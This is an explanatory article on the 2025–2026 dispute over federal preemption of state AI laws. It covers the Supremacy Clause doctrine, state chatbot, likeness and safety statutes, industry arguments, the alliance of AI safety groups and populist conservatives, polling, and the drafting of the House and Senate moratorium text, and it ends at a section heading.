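# The Alliance of AI Safety Advocates and Populist Conservatives Against Federal Preemption of State AI Laws

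## Federal preemption and the state AI laws at stake

Under federal preemption, a valid federal law overrides any conflicting state law, and any state law in a field that Congress has reserved for itself. Whether Congress should preempt state laws on artificial intelligence (AI) has been a central dispute in United States AI policy since 2025. Congress has passed no general AI law, but the states have passed many narrower ones. Technology companies have asked Congress to override these state laws, with support from the "tech right", the investors, executives and officials allied with President Trump who favour light regulation and one national rule.

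The alliance against federal preemption joins people who seldom work together. AI safety groups are mainly concerned about severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control over a system or its use to build weapons. Populist conservatives, the part of the American right that distrusts large technology companies, include the broadcaster Steve Bannon, the lawyer Mike Davis and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. Child-safety campaigners and state officials have also taken part. In July 2025 the alliance helped defeat a moratorium that would have barred states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. The alliance has since fought a rider to the annual defence bill, an executive order and several bills that would pair federal safety rules with preemption.

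### How a federal law overrides a state law

Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" regardless of state law. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, describes the doctrine's branches. Congress can explicitly override state law in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". If a statute has no such provision, a court can still infer preemption from its structure and purpose.

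Conflict preemption, one kind of inferred override, applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. The Supreme Court has found compliance with both laws impossible even where the company could have avoided a violation by no longer selling the product. The other kind, field preemption, applies when federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Nuclear safety is an example, but preempted fields tend to be narrower than they sound. Charlie Bullock notes in *AI Federalism* (2025) that courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on the construction and operation of nuclear plants, but have left many other state laws about those plants in place.

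Congress often adds a savings clause listing the kinds of state law it means to leave untouched, but such a clause protects states less than it seems to. Adkins and colleagues warn that courts may infer preemption beyond the words of an express preemption clause. They also describe a presumption against preemption, under which judges should not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly meant it to. The Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have refused to apply it to express preemption clauses. A state therefore cannot count on a court to rule in its favour when a vaguely worded clause leaves the status of its AI law unclear.

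Congress also decides how far state laws may go beyond the federal rule. For example, the federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and according to the Department of Labor's *Minimum Wage*, a worker covered by both a federal and a state minimum gets the higher of the two. An employer owes $15 where the state minimum is $15, but $7.25 where it is $5. This is floor preemption, in which the federal standard displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. The governing provision, in the U.S. Code's *Relation to other laws* (2024), provides that nothing in the federal act excuses an employer from a higher state or city minimum.

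Under ceiling preemption, Congress would instead set the minimum at $7.25 and forbid states to require more, so the worker in the $15 state would lose the legal right to the extra $7.75 an hour. Suppose a federal AI law required developers to publish safety plans and a state law also required an outside audit. The state could keep its audit requirement if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

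A moratorium with no federal standard differs from both. In the wage example, Congress would abolish the $7.25 rate and also forbid states to set their own minimums. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed a century of technology law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and found that Congress typically supplies a federal rule when it removes the states' rules. They add that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors in that field.

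The closest precedent is the airline act, in which Congress cut back federal regulation and stopped the states from filling the gap. Bullock argues that the act's scope was tiny by comparison. States kept their laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing, whereas the 2025 moratorium would have suspended nearly all state laws written specifically for AI. He concludes that Congress had never preempted so broad a category of state law and "replaced it with nothing".

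### Why the rules came from the states

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no law establishing broad authority over the development or use of AI. This was still true in December 2026, when Utah Republican legislator Doug Fiefia debated preemption in Washington with an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate. None of the three was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive statute in the near term, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Fiefia said states had stepped in because Congress had not acted.

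The formative episode for AI safety groups came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models, known as frontier developers, to guard against extreme harms. Later bills were more modest. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe proposals in three states that mostly asked frontier developers for transparency and whistleblower protections, without creating new liability for harm. No state had enacted a frontier safety law when the Senate voted on the moratorium in July 2025, so the safety groups stood to lose the chance to pass one. California and other states later passed such laws.

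Meanwhile, the federal government was moving away from safety rules. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which ordered an action plan for the new policy, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes the order's priorities as deregulation and promoting innovation. People who wanted binding AI rules soon had to seek them from state governments.

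The usual count of state AI bills in 2025, 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), a paper by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). CCIA is a trade body that, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. The count draws on a legislative database last updated on 10 July 2025, so it misses the second half of the year, including California's autumn laws. Only about one in nine of the bills counted became law, and Bullock argues that the vast majority of enacted AI laws place no meaningful burden on developers.

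By July, according to CCIA's table, Texas had enacted the most new AI laws, with 12, followed by Utah and North Dakota with 10 each. Republicans controlled all three states. New York had enacted five and California three, which complicates the common Republican argument that those two states were setting the nation's AI policy. A federal override would have threatened laws passed by many Republican legislators.

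Most of these laws deal with particular uses of AI. Child safety is the most widely shared concern. Fu and Phillips-Robins, citing a count by the NYU Center on Tech Policy, report that 22 states passed laws in 2024 against using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images. Attention has since turned to companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. According to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws*, California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human, install safeguards for known minors and report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. It also lets individuals sue.

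Likeness laws protect a person's face or voice from imitation. Three states passed them in 2024, and Arkansas's HB 1071 covers commercial uses of an AI-made photograph, voice or likeness. These laws matter most to performers, so states with large music and film industries had their own reason to protect their power to legislate.

Businesses object most to laws on consumer protection and discrimination. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the broadest of these, and advocates of preemption cited it most often. It covered systems that help make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, employment, health care and education, and it required developers to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination before anyone was harmed. Ordinary discrimination law, by contrast, usually holds the employer or landlord liable after the harm has occurred. Governor Jared Polis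 signed the act but expressed reservations. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its version until little of the Colorado model remained. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado delayed its act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a notice-based law. The original version never took effect.

### The case for one national rule

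On 9 June 2025 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than a hundred state and local chambers and trade associations wrote to Senate leaders in support of a ten-year moratorium. The letter's best argument is that state AI laws also affect people in states that have none. A company that wants to sell one product nationwide will build it to satisfy the states that regulate, so people elsewhere get the restricted version even though their own legislators chose not to regulate.

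The industry's economics support the point. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that developers of large models spend heavily before the first sale, then serve each extra customer at low cost, and sell much the same product everywhere. A state that regulates how these models are trained imposes costs on the whole country and has little reason to consider the costs outside its borders. Americans for Tax Reform's *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's AI Moratorium* argues on constitutional grounds that AI is plainly interstate commerce and that Congress should preempt state AI rules as it preempted state taxes through the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

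Small firms have a separate complaint, which is that they have fewer customers than large companies over which to spread the cost of fifty legal reviews. Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. That figure measures only worry and comes from an interested party, but actual conflicts exist. At the December 2026 debate, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, pointed to online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. He also feared that states would define AI products differently and that some services would leave states where compliance became too hard.

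Advocates of preemption also cite competition with China. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* identifies this as the administration's main reason for a hands-off approach, and Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, described fragmented regulation as a threat to national security. Advocates argue that if the United States has only a narrow lead, its engineers and lawyers should not spend their time reworking products for one state after another. An opposing article on the New York State Senate's website, *Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, replies that China regulates AI nationally far more than the United States does and has been catching up anyway. It adds that the alternative to a patchwork of state laws was almost no law at all. That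 second objection is strong against a bare moratorium but much weaker against a bill that contains a real federal rule, and preemption's advocates later moved towards such bills.

In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the predicted chaos from a patchwork of state AI laws had not arrived and that no outlier state was about to set policy for everyone. A year later, the evidence is less favorable to opponents of preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and describes an "increasingly fragmented" set of obligations. Bullock opposes blanket preemption but concedes that frontier AI development is largely interstate commerce and would ideally fall mainly under federal regulation. He also accepts that premature state rules can become hard to undo. He disagrees with industry about the breadth and timing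 of preemption, arguing that Congress should first decide how it wants to regulate and then displace only the state laws that cover the same ground.

The industry's most quoted number is CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Trevor Wagener, the association's chief economist, added $39 billion in contract savings to $561 billion in new tax revenue. For the savings, he assumed that uniform rules would raise AI adoption among the government's professional-services contractors by 20 percent, multiplied that by a 15 percent productivity gain from CCIA's own research, and applied the resulting 3 percent to $1.3 trillion of contracts. For the revenue, he took a Penn Wharton forecast that generative AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and counted the federal government's usual 17.3 percent share of the extra output.

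The $561 billion mostly reflects what AI might be worth to the Treasury and gives very little evidence of what state laws cost, because Wagener credits preemption with all the growth that Penn Wharton forecast from AI, as though AI would add nothing to output while state laws stood. He argues that without a federal law adoption "would likely slow significantly", so that most of the domestic benefits would arrive after the ten-year budget window. That still leaves some benefits within the window, and he doesn't estimate how long the delay would be. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the growth, the same arithmetic would give about $56 billion. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the total at up to $269 billion, using a different growth forecast and a higher productivity gain. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech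 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the $600 billion rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, with no independent estimate behind it.

### The organisations in the alliance

Opponents of preemption feared a wide range of harms, and the groups that recurred in their campaign were just as varied. In May 2025, the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing AI State Preemption* (2025) cited in a single passage AI's role in setting rents, civil rights violations, cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and the production of biological weapons.

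Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies in Washington for safeguards on AI. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager, began as a youth movement and co-sponsored SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute works on extreme risks from technology and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where Bullock works, researches the legal side of AI policy. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, campaigns to warn the public about the dangers of advanced AI.

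Other members came to the issue from outside AI safety. Demand Progress is a progressive group that campaigns on civil liberties and corporate power. Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and lobbies to protect children online. The Article III Project is a conservative legal group that Mike Davis founded to fight for President Trump's judicial nominees.

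## Why populist conservatives and AI safety groups both opposed preemption

Opponents of federal preemption agreed that states should keep the power to regulate AI, but for different reasons. Some objected to Washington overriding the states on any subject. Others wanted to save particular state laws on chatbots or singers' voices. Safety groups wanted at least one legislature to remain able to pass rules on catastrophic risk. Congress could therefore satisfy some of these opponents without satisfying the rest.

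### States' rights

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for President Trump's 2025 budget bill without knowing that it contained the ten-year moratorium. She later posted that the measure was "a violation of state rights" and that she would have voted no (Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). When Republican leaders revived the idea in November, she wrote that states must keep the right to make laws "on AI and anything else for the benefit of their state" (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Because she was defending states' right to legislate on any subject, no list of exempted AI laws could have met her objection.

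On 27 June 2025, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors (2025) wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress. They praised the budget bill and the president's aim of AI dominance but asked Congress to remove the moratorium. As examples of state protections at risk, they cited Arkansas's copyright guidelines for generative AI, protection against the use of a person's likeness without consent, and ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people, as well as Utah's requirement that companies disclose when someone is dealing with an AI.

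The governors also complained that Congress had buried the provision without public debate, and that states would have to wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Washington. A separate bill that set out federal rules would answer both complaints, so the governors left Congress more room to compromise than Greene did.

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida did not sign that letter, but he joined Sanders and Utah's Spencer Cox in criticising the White House's renewed push for preemption in November, according to Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*. In Florida, he promoted an AI "bill of rights" that would have placed safeguards on the industry. The proposal failed, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). A federal ban on state AI rules would have prevented the state from trying again.

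### Children

Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, learned of the moratorium after her legislature had gone home. The legislature, which meets every two years, had just passed a law to protect children from AI-related harms. Paxton told Woolf that the moratorium would undo that law and that she would have to wait two years to do anything about it. She wants Texas to remain a "light touch" state, but she spent more than 20 years as a teacher and school counsellor and does not want companies to "beta-test on our kids".

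Parents gave the campaign some of its most painful evidence. Matthew and Maria Raine testified before Congress in September 2025 about their son Adam, who had taken his own life in April at the age of 16. His father told senators that a chatbot had encouraged him, and the family is suing OpenAI for wrongful death. The testimony came too late to influence the Senate's July vote, but in November Representative Doris Matsui of California and dozens of other House Democrats cited Adam's death in a letter against adding preemption to the defence bill. They argued that Congress should not tell states to stand aside when families had no meaningful federal protection (Office of Representative Matsui, 2025).

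Child-safety organisations made the same argument before the July vote. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025), its head, James Steyer, objected that the moratorium would leave "families to fend for themselves" and had no place in a budget bill. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life, named specific laws at risk, including a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from advertising to their users. The institute explained in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* that the law keeps companies from profiting from customers in distress.

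### Big Tech, jobs and artists

Mike Davis of the Article III Project calls preemption without federal rules "AI amnesty". On Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, he compared it to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Davis believes that by protecting a young industry, Congress helped create unaccountable monopolies, according to South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*. He expects the same to happen with AI companies.

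The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the largest technology companies, also used the word "amnesty". It rejected the Senate's last-minute compromise in June even though that text exempted some child-safety laws. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, disputed the "amnesty" label. In *One Rulebook for AI* he promised that preemption would leave state child-safety laws alone and would not force communities to host data centres.

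Senator Hawley is the leading voice on jobs. He often repeats a forecast, which POLITICO attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Opposing preemption does little directly to prevent these losses, because state laws on AI and work mostly concern discrimination in hiring.

Artists had a more direct interest in state law. In May 2025, the artists' rights blog The Trichordist called the moratorium a gift to "data-hungry monopolies" (*Big Beautiful AI Safe Harbor*, 2025). On the right, a RedState column (2025) criticized Meta and OpenAI for profiting from professional work without paying for it, and noted that a pirated library of books includes titles by Trump and his children. The column quoted Davis, who answered the argument about Chinese competition by saying that Americans "don't have to steal content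 to compete with China".

Copyright is mostly federal law, however, so preemption threatened performers mainly by putting at risk the state laws that protect their voice and likeness. The best known is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024. It bans copying an artist's voice with any technology, not just AI, but legislators passed it because AI had made the copying easy. Many preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws, which do not single out AI. The Institute for Law & AI warns in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* that it is unclear whether a court would consider a law like Tennessee's generally applicable.

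Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee told the Senate that Congress could not block states from protecting "Tennessee creators and precious children" until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation". She objected to the timing but accepted that federal law might eventually replace Tennessee's.

### Religious objections

Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, wrote a book against transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He told Woolf that building advanced AI is among the "most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Allen, who calls himself a heterodox Christian, thinks developers want to copy the human mind and then make something greater that would serve as a god. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says evangelicals similarly believe that God made humans in his image and gave them a special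 place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them.

Other believers had milder worries. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" rather than slowing down, and they asked people to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Jeff Grenell, a pastor who signed the letter, fears that AI is replacing critical thinking. He lets his students use it to outline a sermon but not to write one.

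The ministers and Allen would want very different policies. Sensible rules might satisfy the ministers, but Allen objects to the goal of building machines that surpass human beings. The safety groups also fear such machines, though for a different reason. If developers proved they could control them, that would remove much of the safety groups' objection but none of Allen's.

### Why safety groups needed the states

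Peyton Hornberger, who handles communications at the Alliance for Secure AI, divides the concerns of AI's critics into immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen a mental health crisis, and long-term or existential risks. By mid-2025 many states had laws on immediate harms, but none had a law on catastrophic risk. The federal government was retreating from safety rules, so a moratorium would have blocked such a law in the only legislatures where it had a realistic chance of passing.

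The House's version of the moratorium would have prevented California from enforcing SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed that September. The law sets transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. Matsui and her colleagues noted that Anthropic endorsed it and Meta called it "a positive step", whereas the federal government had yet to "even seriously discuss" a comprehensive law on AI safety.

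Safety groups defended state power because Congress had not acted, and many would have preferred a strong national law. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Woolf that he was optimistic about Congress, citing the Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law against non-consensual deepfakes. Bullock, too, would ideally leave frontier development mainly to federal regulators. If Congress offered strict safety rules in exchange for overriding the states, many safety advocates would be tempted to accept, but Greene would have to object on principle.

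### The 2025 National Conservatism Conference

The populist case against AI received its fullest public hearing in early September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon) in Washington, an annual gathering of the nationalist right. Speakers on technology at earlier conferences had mostly discussed censorship, economic concentration and its effects on American culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). This time the organisers gave AI two sessions, and Rachel Bovard, one of the organisers, said in her opening speech that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism", as WORLD reports in *The right's looming war over AI*.

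Senator Josh Hawley raised most of the alliance's complaints in a speech on 4 September. In the passages his office published as *ICYMI* (2025), he argued that AI was entrenching the most powerful people in the world, that it could put millions out of work, and that transhumanism was incompatible with the American belief in the common man. He called the protection of children the "lodestar" for any guardrails and asked for technical standards on chatbots and serious thought about age verification. He closed with a religious argument that human beings are "creatures—not gods" and should let no class of men rule over them.

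In the sharpest exchange, Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, confronted Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. Sankar had just compared technology founders to the Founding Fathers. Miller told him that the AI industry shared almost no beliefs with national conservatism and wanted mass unemployment. The Verge reported the exchange, and *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces much of the Verge's account.

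Appeals to competition with China did not persuade these speakers either. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said that the government, in arguing for speed, was asking Americans to give up a happier future for their children, and he proposed working with labour unions, which conservatives have usually opposed. Bannon warned of a "downside that nobody understands", even though he demanded an immediate economic break with China at the same conference.

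Readers of LessWrong, many of whom work on AI safety, disagreed about whether to trust conservative allies. Miller wrote that safety advocates could fight Trump's pro-industry advisers effectively through conservative influencers who already wanted AI regulation, or even a pause. One commenter replied that many of the conservatives' complaints were about AI with liberal opinions, which a company could fix by changing its chatbot's politics without making it safer. The commenter added that Trump's supporters would follow Trump, so the alliance could collapse if he told them to abandon it. Miller asked in reply how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI safety.

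The NatCon speakers opposed rapid AI development even though Trump had already backed it. That counts against the commenter's prediction, at least for activists. Miller is weaker evidence of a conservative awakening because, as another commenter pointed out, he already belonged to the AI safety community.

### Which partners a compromise could win over

Preemption's supporters most often offered a carve-out for child safety. The table shows how far that offer would go towards meeting each concern.

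| Concern | Who holds it | State laws that protect it | Would a child-safety carve-out satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States' rights | Greene, Sanders, DeSantis, Cox | Every state AI law, and the power to pass more | No |
| Children | Paxton, the Raines, Common Sense Media, Hawley | California's SB 243 on companion chatbots; Utah's mental health chatbot law; bans on AI-made child sexual abuse material | Largely, if states could still pass new laws |
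| Power of Big Tech | Davis, Bannon, the Tech Oversight Project | Laws that give AI companies duties or liability, such as Utah's disclosure rule | No |
| Jobs | Hawley, Toscano | Very few; most concern discrimination in hiring | No |
| Voice, likeness and creative work | Performers, Blackburn, Davis | Tennessee's ELVIS Act; Arkansas's HB 1071 | No; creators need their own exemption |
| Religious objection to superhuman AI | Allen, some evangelicals | None directly | No |
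| Catastrophic risk | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI | California's SB 53 | No |

Paxton and the child-safety groups are the easiest to win over, if they trust the wording. Courts can read a savings clause narrowly, and the Tech Oversight Project's reaction in June shows that a written exemption may not be enough. Blackburn would also need protection for musicians. By April 2026 she was arguing in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* for a single federal standard, with children's safety as a main reason.

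Davis told Bannon's audience that any federal law must address the "four Cs" of children, conservatives, communities and creators. By conservatives he means protection from censorship and political bias in AI systems. Sacks's promises on child safety and data centres partly addressed two of the four. Catastrophic risk is not on Davis's list, so Congress could meet all his terms and still override SB 53. This left the safety groups in the weakest position of any partner, because they depended on allies who could accept a deal that gave the safety groups nothing.

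### What Republican voters told pollsters

Opponents of preemption often cite a Gallup survey in which 79 percent of Republicans favoured rules for AI safety and data security. Gallup published it in September 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that studies technological competition. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a nationally representative survey of adults. Respondents could choose to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of all adults, 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed.

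Matsui and her colleagues quoted these figures in their letter against preemption, but Gallup had not asked about preemption or which rules people had in mind. Republicans who wanted a single national rulebook and those who wanted separate state rules could both have answered in favor of rules.

Three other polls did ask about blocking the states:

- In May 2025 Echelon Insights polled 1,022 voters for Common Sense Media about a provision in the budget bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31.
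- On 18 June 2025 YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024, on behalf of the Institute for Family Studies, whether they supported legislation "that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Overall 55 percent were opposed and 18 percent in favour, and Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points.
- In November 2025 the same two organisations asked whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The sample was 1,000, according to the institute's *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026). Trump voters opposed the idea by 43 percent to 25, and 32 percent were unsure.

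These results are better evidence, although opponents of preemption commissioned all three polls. *Poll*, the institute's summary of the November poll, claims majorities against preemption "across parties", but only 43 percent of Trump voters opposed it. The pollsters also described a ban on state laws with nothing to replace them, and Republicans might answer differently if the ban came with a federal safety law.

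In May 2026, POLITICO reported that 59 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules, while 24 percent wanted to leave them to the states. Voters can prefer a national standard and still dislike a ban on state laws. In an Echelon poll, 73 percent of all voters wanted both the federal government and the states to regulate AI.

Poll results also change when respondents can assign responsibility to more than one body. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, conducted on 15–18 May, in which 51 percent assigned a great deal of responsibility for AI to the federal government, 39 percent to state governments and 54 percent to the technology industry. Among Republicans, 77 percent put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

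Support for caution is also weaker among the voters closest to Trump. POLITICO found that 54 percent of Trump voters outside his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement would put safety first even if China moved faster, while MAGA voters split evenly, at 42 percent each. In another poll, reported in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 57 percent of MAGA supporters were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 36 percent of all voters. Bannon and Davis speak largely to MAGA supporters, who may be more willing than the two men to accept federal AI rules backed by Trump.

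Few of these surveys measure how much the issue matters to people when they vote. In *Views of AI and data centers*, the progressive polling group Navigator Research found that 59 percent of Republicans favoured more AI regulation, but few Americans called AI a top priority, and Republicans viewed the technology favourably on balance. Republicans' worries are often more about everyday harms than the safety groups' are. When Narrative Strategies, a public-affairs firm, asked voters in June 2026 to tick every concern they had about AI, 58 percent of the 458 Republicans chose misinformation and scams, 48 percent privacy, 47 percent jobs and 46 percent children's use of AI.

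The Institute for Family Studies argues in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* that Republican candidates who side with the industry would lose votes. But its survey asked people to react to candidates' positions on AI, and in an election voters also weigh prices, immigration and other issues. Republican senators could reasonably conclude from all these polls that a vote for preemption would be unpopular but would seldom lose them the election.

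## What the 2025 moratorium would have done

Republicans in Congress wrote three main versions of the moratorium in May and June 2025. They differed in their exemptions, who could enforce them, and how much money a state would risk by resisting.

### The House ban

The House passed the first version in May as section 43201(c) of its budget bill, *H.R. 1*. For ten years after enactment, until 2035, no state, city or county could have enforced any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed such laws during that time.

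The House defined an automated decision system broadly, as any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced a human decision. This definition could cover an ordinary credit score. Steve Elkins, a Democratic state representative in Minnesota, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the ban would probably override parts of the privacy law he had written. Those parts regulate consumer profiling and do not mention artificial intelligence.

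The House exempted any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty. Other laws had to meet three conditions, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces in plain text:

- The law's main purpose and effect had to be to help companies deploy AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits.
- The law could not place substantive requirements on AI, such as design standards, documentation or civil liability, unless they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems in the same way.
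- Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.

Because the drafters joined these conditions with "and", a literal reading would have exempted a state's general consumer protection law only if its main purpose was also to promote AI. Bullock notes disagreement over the exact scope of the House text, but the exemption gave states little reason for confidence either way.

The ban needed no federal agency to enforce it, because a company accused of breaking a state AI law could have cited the ban in its defence. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems, but the ban did not depend on that money. States would have been unable to enforce their AI laws but would not have lost any federal funds.

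### The Senate version and the broadband money

Republicans put the House ban in a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by simple majority without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out of such bills any provision that does not affect the budget, or affects it only incidentally to some other policy aim. In *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, judged that a standalone ban was unlikely to survive that rule.

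Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal spending. He chose the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to fund broadband in 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025). Its $42.45 billion was already committed to the states, but they had spent almost none of it.

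The committee released its draft on 5 June. TCAI, a group that follows state AI bills, published the full text in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). Cruz kept the ten-year ban and added $500 million to BEAD, which states could use for AI infrastructure as well as broadband. A state that enforced its AI laws could receive no further BEAD commitments, and the Commerce Department could take back money it had already committed. The draft still exempted requirements under generally applicable laws, "such as a body of common law", but dropped the House's exemption for criminal provisions.

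Cruz's supporters described the moratorium as a condition that states could decline. But the Center for American Progress argued in *The Senate’s AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the 5 June draft contained a separate ban covering every state, including those that took no broadband money. The draft's wording supports this reading. One subsection withheld funds from states that broke the moratorium, while the next simply forbade states to enforce AI laws.

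The committee then rewrote the ban to cover only states that received new BEAD commitments after the bill became law, and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". Axios (2025) reported on 23 June that the changes had been crucial to winning over the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Axios that the most important change let the administration rescind a state's BEAD grants and restart them only if the state agreed to the pause.

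Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, used Utah as an example in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. The Commerce Department had committed $317 million to Utah, but the state had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that the new wording would stop Utah from distributing the money until it certified that it was complying with the pause. To comply, Utah would have to stop enforcing its AI disclosure law. If it refused, the department could withdraw the $317 million and give it to states that had agreed.

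Cruz said that the condition applied only to the new $500 million and that "states that voluntarily seek these funds must agree to temporarily pause AI regulations". But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the scheme, wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which a voluntary scheme could do only if every state joined.

The parliamentarian had approved the text but then asked for clearer language, and Cruz published another draft on 27 June. LawAI's commentary on that draft, *The AI moratorium*, explained that the department could now take back BEAD money only from states that had accepted part of the new $500 million. A state could therefore refuse the new money and keep both its AI laws and its original broadband grant. A state that accepted any new money and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could still lose its entire grant.

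This made the offer a poor bargain for most states. An equal split of $500 million among 56 recipients would give each about $9 million, so Utah would risk $317 million to gain $9 million. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* argued that states might forgo a share of $500 million to regulate AI but would find it much harder to give up a share of $42 billion. President Trump returned to BEAD as leverage in his December 2025 executive order.

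### Who could enforce the Senate version

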